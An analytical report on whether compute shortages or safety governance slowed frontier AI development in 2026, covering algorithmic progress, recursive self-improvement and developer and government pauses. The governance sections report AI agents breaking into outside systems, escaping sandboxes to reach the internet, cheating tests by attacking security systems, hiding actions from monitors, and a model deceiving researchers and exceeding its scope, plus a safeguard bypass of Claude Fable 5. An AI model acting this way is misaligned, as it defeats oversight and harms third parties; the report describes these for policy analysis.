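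Whitfill and colleagues use their own model to infer a rate of algorithmic progress similar to Epoch AI's. A seven-month doubling time means the time horizon grows 3.3-fold a year. With γ at 0.45, efficiency multiplied by compute must grow about 14-fold a year. Training compute accounts for roughly a factor of four, which leaves about 3.5 for algorithms. The 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold, so the close match may be partly luck.

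Newer estimates tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) says the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, "possibly even ten times or more". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year. The estimate is based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute between 2023 and 2025, so it mostly measures how fast followers catch up. Catching up is probably easier than leading, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on a stronger model's answers. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the frontier would move without more compute.

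The most important result for a slowdown is that many improvements help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at different amounts of compute. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while many other innovations showed little such effect. They traced a 6,930-fold efficiency gain by 2023 and attributed close to 90% of it, in logarithmic terms, to innovations that depend on scale. That is a factor of nearly 2,900, multiplied by about 2.4 from everything else.

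Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show what this could mean with an extreme example:

**capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T**

Suppose capability equals the smaller of T, the amount of training compute, and A, the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100 and A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until the developer gets more compute. Progress that looks purely algorithmic would therefore stall soon after compute growth did.

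Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation of the result, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs. If compute stopped growing, developers would have a reason to look for methods that work better in small runs, as academic laboratories already do. No one knows how much they would find, since the leading companies have not had to try.

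GPT-5 is good evidence that a better model does not always need a larger final training run. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI could have developed GPT-5 without more compute for experiments, because most of OpenAI's research compute goes to experiments rather than final runs, and its total research compute was growing quickly at the time.

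### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if staff numbers kept growing at their old rate, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. In the example above, reaching a time horizon of one working month would then take about 25 months instead of 27.

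AI could change this, because a company might run the equivalent of millions of researchers. Whether that would help depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, scarce compute eventually caps the pace of research, however many researchers there are.

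*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, so Whitfill and Wu could observe how far the companies shifted towards it. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

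They then measured compute instead by how many experiments near the size of a frontier training run a company could afford. Compute has become cheaper, but frontier runs have grown so fast that each such experiment now costs more relative to salaries. With this measure, the elasticity was about zero, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The data are too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments that year took about nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two sources may define research differently, but the gap is large enough to make both elasticities doubtful.

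Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks that AI labour could replace compute for quite some time. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out his case with a standard formula from economics:

**speed of progress = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1÷ρ)**

K is compute, L is research labour, and both start at 1. The parameter ρ also measures how easily one can substitute for the other. A ρ of zero corresponds to an elasticity of 1, and negative values correspond to elasticities below 1. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour can speed up progress by a factor of at most 2^(1 ÷ |ρ|).

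| ρ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 times | no limit |
| −0.1 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 (an estimate for US manufacturing) | 5 times | 6 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Estimates from manufacturing come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, and he considers it a huge leap to apply them to a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of more workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be about six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company could run more experiments on the same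 chips.

Researchers mainly disagree about whether those experiments must be close to frontier size. Davidson points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has been falling for a decade. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods that became more valuable as training runs grew, which weakens this argument. A company with a fixed stock of chips would lose that source of improvement.

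Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are more sceptical. They compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. At OpenAI, compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while algorithmic efficiency tripled. In natural logarithms, with compute counting for two-thirds of the inputs, that gives:

return to research = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

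A return above 1 would let AI-run research accelerate itself if labour were the only input. With compute fixed, only labour, a third of the inputs, can grow, and the return falls to about 0.3. The other method, which counts published papers, gives returns above 1, but the same correction for fixed compute brings them below 1 too. The correction assumes ρ is zero, the optimistic end of Davidson's range.

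The correction ignores the extra experiments that better algorithms allow, so it does not refute Davidson. Ho and Whitfill consider the data and models weak, and suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to measure how much they discover with each. A large AI company could run this test more easily than anyone else, though doing so would leave some of its expensive researchers short of compute.

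Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a "software intelligence explosion", by which he means a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden think such an explosion would probably fit more than three years of progress into less than one. If they are right, a company that could not buy another chip might still progress faster than the industry does now.

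### Is AI speeding up its own development enough?

Cunningham and colleagues look for the point at which AI progress would accelerate even if human labour and training compute stopped growing. Past that point, a hard limit on compute would no longer be enough to slow AI progress.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On past data, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute raises the index by about 6.5 points, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same. They also assume a return to research of 1, so that 2.7 times the research effort makes algorithms 2.7 times as efficient. For progress to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort 2.7-fold. The requirement for each point is then:

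1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or about 15% more research effort

The best available figure is lower. Anthropic's staff reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, after a rise of some 16 points on the index since early 2025:

4^(1÷16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9% per point

The true figure is probably even lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and being four times as productive at coding does not speed up the experiments. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be 2% to 4% per point.

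The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the true figure were ten, as Epoch AI's newer estimate allows, and research inputs had grown no faster, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

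AI's contribution to research is also growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, models released in 2025 did better half the time, and by April 2026 its newest model did better 64% of the time. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

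A more direct test suggests that the gains run out quickly. METR researchers gave AI agents a budget to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little progress after spending the first few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns declined much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence of how later models would do. They fit the expectation in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that adding agents and compute will lead to more and more repetition.

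Whitfill co-authored the slowdown model, the elasticity estimates, Ho and Whitfill's essay and the Cunningham paper, so their findings that compute matters are not independent. The case for a compute bottleneck is still somewhat stronger than the case against it, because methods that need scale have driven much of past progress and the best estimate of AI's help with research is below the threshold. If compute growth slowed markedly, AI progress would probably slow too, though perhaps by less than the proportional rule predicts.

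Shortages of money, chips or electricity could push compute growth below trend in 2027 or 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. If that happens, AI systems could become useful as researchers just as chips become scarce, and running them would leave fewer chips for experiments, training and paying customers.

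## Has governance already slowed frontier developers?

Money, chips or electricity could push the growth of compute below trend in 2027 or 2028. But safety and security decisions had already stopped some frontier work in 2026:

| Start | Who decided | What stopped | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US government, through an export-control order | access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 1 July |
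| mid-2026 | OpenAI | internal use of a new model built for long tasks | OpenAI had changed the safeguards, when limited access returned |
| July or August | OpenAI | reinforcement learning on models meant for release | two weeks later |
| July or August | OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| summer | Anthropic | outside cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | several weeks later |
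| 20 September | OpenAI | reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 1 October |
| late September | OpenAI | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

Whether governance came first depends on why each of these things stopped and on how much progress it cost.

### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and let each kind of work resume once it was secure. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

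OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August it announced that its unreleased model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its own safety rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that the rules then call for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI may have been the first frontier developer to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

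OpenAI slowed Astra under a rule it had written more than a year earlier. The two-week pause was more of an improvised response to the break-in, which did not involve Astra. Both count as governance because OpenAI deliberately held back training that it had the chips and power to run. Ordinary quality control doesn't explain them well, since OpenAI restricted research as well as products. Legal caution may have contributed, because a company whose software breaks into other companies' computers could be sued whatever its safety rules require.

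The Critical rule is less strict than it sounds because OpenAI itself decides whether a model is at that level, writes the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, formally rated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The company began rolling the model out two days later. By 27 October it had also released GPT-6.1 Terra, a much cheaper model at the same level, to most of its paying subscribers.

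The delay may still have made Astra safer. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI designed and ran these tests itself, and another of its models soon found a way out of a restricted environment.

### Eleven days in September

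OpenAI stopped training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. After the pause, training had to run without internet access.

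During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own services, and used them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

Outsiders had little say in whether these repairs were adequate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

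This pause was also a safety decision, and it too may have had a legal motive, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pause did not stop the company's product launches. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, OpenAI released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week after the pause began.

### What the pauses cost

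The time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every four months, or 17 weeks, so the cost of a pause is at most:

**doublings lost = length of the pause ÷ doubling time = 2 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.12**

Since 2^0.12 is about 1.09, a developer on course for a model that completes 16-hour tasks would instead have one that completes tasks of about 14.7 hours. The September pause set progress back by at most another 0.09 of a doubling, which would bring the task length down to just under 14 hours. If the hold on OpenAI's largest run began in mid-July, it lasted about six weeks, or a third of a doubling time, but it overlapped with the first pause.

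These estimates probably overstate the effect of the pauses themselves, because they assume all progress stopped. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations during the longer hold, and its researchers could work on other things.

On the other hand, the estimates leave out lasting costs. OpenAI says that its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 18 August a significant number of research workloads were still waiting to meet them. Its new monitoring system also uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If that applied to all of OpenAI's compute, the company would need 1.2 times as much to do the same work. With compute growing fourfold a year, it would make up the difference in:

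log 1.2 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.13 years, or about seven weeks

Monitoring could therefore delay OpenAI longer than the two pauses combined. Seven weeks is an upper limit, because OpenAI monitors only some of its work this way. The delay would also happen only once, and useful compute would then grow as fast as before.

The pauses had no visible effect on the growth of the industry's compute. Both took place mostly in the third quarter of 2026, when the five largest spenders' capex was 118% higher than a year earlier. OpenAI left some of its compute unused for a few weeks, but its suppliers kept building more.

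### Safety or quality control?

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. Gangwar, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that in internal tests the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

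These safety problems are also product defects. A bank that asks an agent to build a financial model does not want it to open other files and then lie about it. A company that cared only about sales might also have cancelled the release, so this case is weak evidence that the developer held back for safety's sake.

In any case, the delay kept a better model from customers for only a few weeks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October it had meant to launch. It presented the model as its most capable for complex professional work.

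OpenAI's decision to pause internal use of its long-task model fits the safety explanation better, because the pause didn't affect customers. IT Brief New Zealand quotes OpenAI as saying that it used the failures to build better tests and safeguards, then restored limited access. OpenAI made the first controls deliberately strict and later loosened them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

Anthropic disclosed its own pauses on 31 August 2026, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, after its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. It halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. These pauses were a form of governance, probably motivated in part by legal caution, but they affected only part of Anthropic's training.

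### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

The US government imposed the only restraint in the table that a developer did not choose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on both.

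Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

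The order counts as governance, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind. It applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic cut off American users as well out of legal caution. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it may have slowed some of the company's research.

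Anthropic argued that the order was a mistake. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. According to a summary of its 12 June statement, *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the company also warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt all new model releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but the argument has merit. If, as the company thinks, no developer can make a model completely immune to such tricks, then a government that withdraws a model whenever someone finds a trick that works on it could withdraw any model.

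The two sides settled in less than three weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access the next day. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

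The suspension cost Anthropic sales and gave rivals an opportunity. But the order restricted access to finished models and did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, so it probably had little effect on the pace of progress. The suspension matters mainly because a government with no AI licensing law withdrew a frontier model from the market within three days of its release.

### What the White House framework can block

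The White House's framework for evaluating frontier models has no formal power to block a model's release. President Trump ordered it on 2 June, ten days before the export controls. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials use classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models the framework covers. A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before releasing it to trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit.

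The framework also leaves out many models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights are not public, and only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, so the framework would check finished models rather than training.

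A full 30-day wait would equal about a quarter of a doubling, twice as much as OpenAI's first pause. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues warn in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the wait could delay new capabilities for companies that depend on frontier models. But the developer could keep training its next model during the wait, and the delay would be shorter if the review ran alongside the developer's own final tests.

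Some observers think the framework is stricter in practice than on paper. The Next Web calls it "a de facto gating mechanism" because the tests are classified and companies cannot publicly challenge the thresholds. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it voluntary with "mandatory implications". Marcus (2026) says in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that Trump is regulating AI even as he denounces regulation.

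The export controls make this argument more convincing, because a developer that refused a review would know that the government had already used them to force a model off the market. But the government might also use them against a model it had reviewed. Outsiders can't tell how demanding the reviews are, since the White House has not published the framework. OpenAI itself decided to delay Astra in August, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

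### Weaker pledges and a voluntary accord

During the same period as these temporary restraints, some of the written commitments behind them weakened. Anthropic had promised to pause development of powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026 for cases where it had no significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

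A lead is hard to keep in this industry, so the exception could cover most situations in which a pause would matter. In August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls this "a bit of a script flip". Yet Anthropic did pause its riskier training environments that summer. Companies' promises are therefore an unreliable guide to their actions, which may be more or less cautious than promised.

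OpenAI is also changing its safety rules after an incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented the new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards. Because OpenAI sets these rules itself, it could also loosen them if a competitor pulled ahead.

On 29 September, Trump signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and accept outside audits and board oversight. The accord sets no limit on capabilities or compute. Trump calls it "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would break no law.

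Five days later, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Its report is due in early February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will consider whether the law should require companies to notify the government of security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. This requirement would give officials evidence sooner but would not by itself slow companies down. Clayton says in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) that the government should be informed at each step but that "we're also not holding people back".

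### Calls for a slower pace

Pressure to slow down also came from within the industry. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, the only one a company can take alone. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

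Evaluators can slow a developer only if someone acts on what they find. In their review, METR and Redwood found serious weaknesses but had to take OpenAI's word that it had fixed them.

The executives' agreement had not produced a joint slowdown by December. No law or enforceable agreement required one, and WPXI reports that the companies were continuing to develop more advanced models. A new advocacy group, Irreplaceable, had begun a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. The campaign had some public sympathy, since 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast.

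Competition may explain why the executives agreed so readily but did so little together, because it gives each company a reason not to slow down first. OpenAI and Anthropic were also raising money that autumn and needed to show investors growth.

### Did safety rules bind first?

For a few weeks in 2026, OpenAI's own safety rules were the binding constraint on part of its work. It could have resumed reinforcement learning on its paused models by dropping those rules, but not by adding chips or electricity. No hard limit had yet markedly slowed the growth of compute, so this is a counterexample to the claim that governance constrains developers only after physical and economic limits do. OpenAI also stopped twice while its rivals carried on, which weakens the premise that companies never do so.

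The opposite reading is that the restraints were brief and mostly voluntary. OpenAI decided when to stop, what to repair and when to start again. A company loses little by pausing for two weeks, so doing so is weak evidence that it would pause for six months and let a rival overtake it. The government's order against Fable 5 was compulsory, but it did not restrict training and lasted less than three weeks.

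AI companies were already rationing their services in 2026 because they lacked chips, which complicates the first reading. If a shortage counts as a constraint, the case that chips came first is as strong as the case that safety rules did.

Governance had not yet constrained frontier development by the stricter test of a marked slowdown. Suppose a developer's compute normally grows fourfold a year. A halt would have to stop that growth for about four months to bring the year's growth down to 2.5-fold, the recent growth rate of chip sales. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and its stock of chips could keep growing during them.

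## Are some shortages caused by governance?

OpenAI's pauses and the order against Claude Fable 5 were decisions about AI itself. Public bodies also make decisions for other reasons, and some of these limit the electricity, land and chips developers can get. In August 2026, for example, Texas stopped approving grid connections for new data centres because of a letter from the governor. A company waiting there lacked power, just as it would if its transformer were late, but a government decision caused the shortage.

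### The Texas pause

Texas has more working data centres than any state except Virginia (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). It also accounts for about a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due by 2030, according to an estimate cited in the Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

On 3 August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told state regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, to audit the data centres waiting for connections and to approve none until the audit was complete. TPR's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep electricity affordable, the grid reliable and water supplies sufficient. The audit also covers noise, traffic and tax breaks. Abbott did not mention any danger from AI, and his letter praised the state's "national leadership in technological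 innovation and investment".

The pause covered every data centre in ERCOT's queue, whether for AI, cloud services or cryptocurrency, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The pause probably did not cover sites that generate all their own power, or the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) advised developers in a hurry to consider starting without an ERCOT connection.

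The queue overstates how much capacity the pause held back, because developers could never have built most of what was requested. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, while the state's record peak demand is 91 gigawatts.

The state's share of planned capacity gives a better upper limit. If US data centres for AI had 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and doubled their power every year, they would grow from 30 gigawatts to 60 during 2027. If a quarter of the new capacity were in Texas and none of it opened, the total would reach only 52.5 gigawatts:

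52.5 ÷ 30 = 1.75-fold growth instead of twofold

Assuming chips become 40% more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 2.5-fold instead of 2.8-fold. The real effect in 2027 should be much smaller, because most sites due to open that year already have approval.

The pause has also been short compared with the usual wait for power. ERCOT postponed a study to decide how much electricity each large project in the first group could have. Developers had put up $50,000 per megawatt to take part, or $50 million for a gigawatt site. If approvals restarted on 17 December, when regulators were due to discuss the audit, the pause would have lasted four and a half months. That would add about 8% to a 55-month wait for a connection. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, since ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects,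 mostly data center proposals*).

A second pause, on environmental permits, began on 21 September and ended in mid-November. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners found some permits still getting through, so the state agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system. Soon after normal reviews resumed, the agency issued an air pollution permit for a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, plans to build in south Texas, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

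KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that ERCOT was still completing its audit of more than 400 projects in early December. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who defeated Abbott in November, may impose a longer freeze after she takes office as governor on 19 January. She has promised to block all new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. Her stated concerns are also water, electricity and local control. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) notes that the freeze's length and legal reach are uncertain.

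Hinojosa doubts she can stop projects that already have approval, according to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*. One bill with majority support in the state senate would set rules on water, grid use and tax breaks from 1 September 2027. If she kept the freeze until then, it would last more than seven months.

### Local bans and power caps

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new restrictions in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers count up to 45 measures. About half were in Ohio. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings on large industrial projects.

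The restrictions vary widely. At least six places voted for outright bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, about three-quarters of voters supported a ban. A Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many other measures only pause new projects for 180 days or limit their power, typically to 25 megawatts.

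A 25-megawatt cap would prevent sites for frontier training from opening, while still allowing ordinary data centres. A site under the cap could run only about 9,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, one-fortieth as many as a gigawatt campus.

Voters' main concerns about data centers were practical. In Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026), Ohio Northern University professor Keith Durkin cites rising household electricity bills and an unreliable grid. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) adds pollution and voters' wish for a say in what companies build nearby.

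Dislike of AI may have played a part too. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined the two, so we can't tell how many voters were worried about AI itself. The measures mostly regulate power, size and local approval, and they would also apply to a building where no AI was trained.

Trackers count these measures but not the megawatts they affect. The affected capacity is probably small, since each measure covers a single community and state law often protects approved projects. Measures in larger markets could affect more. The board of Loudoun County in Virginia, the state with the most data centres, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline from the trade publication DCD. Georgia elected a governor who campaigned partly on a moratorium.

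### A law to speed up construction

Congress moved in the opposite direction with a permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate passed it on 19 November and the House on 1 December, and President Trump signed it two days later. Its supporters want more electricity and lower power bills. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists calls it "agnostic about what gets built" in KIOS's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026).

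The law sets a two-year target for major federal environmental reviews, which now take more than four years on average, according to EC&M's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Accelerate Energy Infrastructure Development*. According to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*, opponents will also have 150 days to bring many kinds of lawsuit against a project, agencies will find it harder to revoke permits, and federal regulators will be able to approve some power lines between states when state permitting stalls.

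Although other provisions help the industry, one requires data centres to pay for the new generation and transmission they need, as CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* reports. Most developers can probably afford this, because electricity is a small part of their costs. Two senators from Oregon sought a vote on banning data centres from public land, but Republicans blocked it, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026).

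Reports on the law include no estimate of how many gigawatts it will add, and it will take years to have much effect. If a four-year review began in early 2027, construction of a new power line could start in 2031. Under the two-year target, it could start in 2029 if the agencies meet the target and the equipment arrives in time. The law therefore cannot relieve a power shortage in 2028. It does show that part of the long wait for power lines comes from legal procedure, which Congress can change, rather than engineering.

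### Chips for China

US export controls are the clearest case of a government restraining AI by restricting a physical input. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. The controls are mainly meant to keep the chips from China's military and preserve an American lead. CEPA's Elly Rostoum describes this as keeping China "compute-constrained".

The Trump administration relaxed the controls in January 2026. Officials had normally refused licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but they now judge each application separately, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Exporters must show that US customers have enough chips and will not lose factory capacity to Chinese orders. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument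 of Economic Statecraft*, report that sales to China are capped at half of US sales and carry a 25% tariff. The change excluded more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell.

By 11 May the government had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. One reason may be that Beijing reportedly allows purchases only in exceptional circumstances, to support its own chip industry. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

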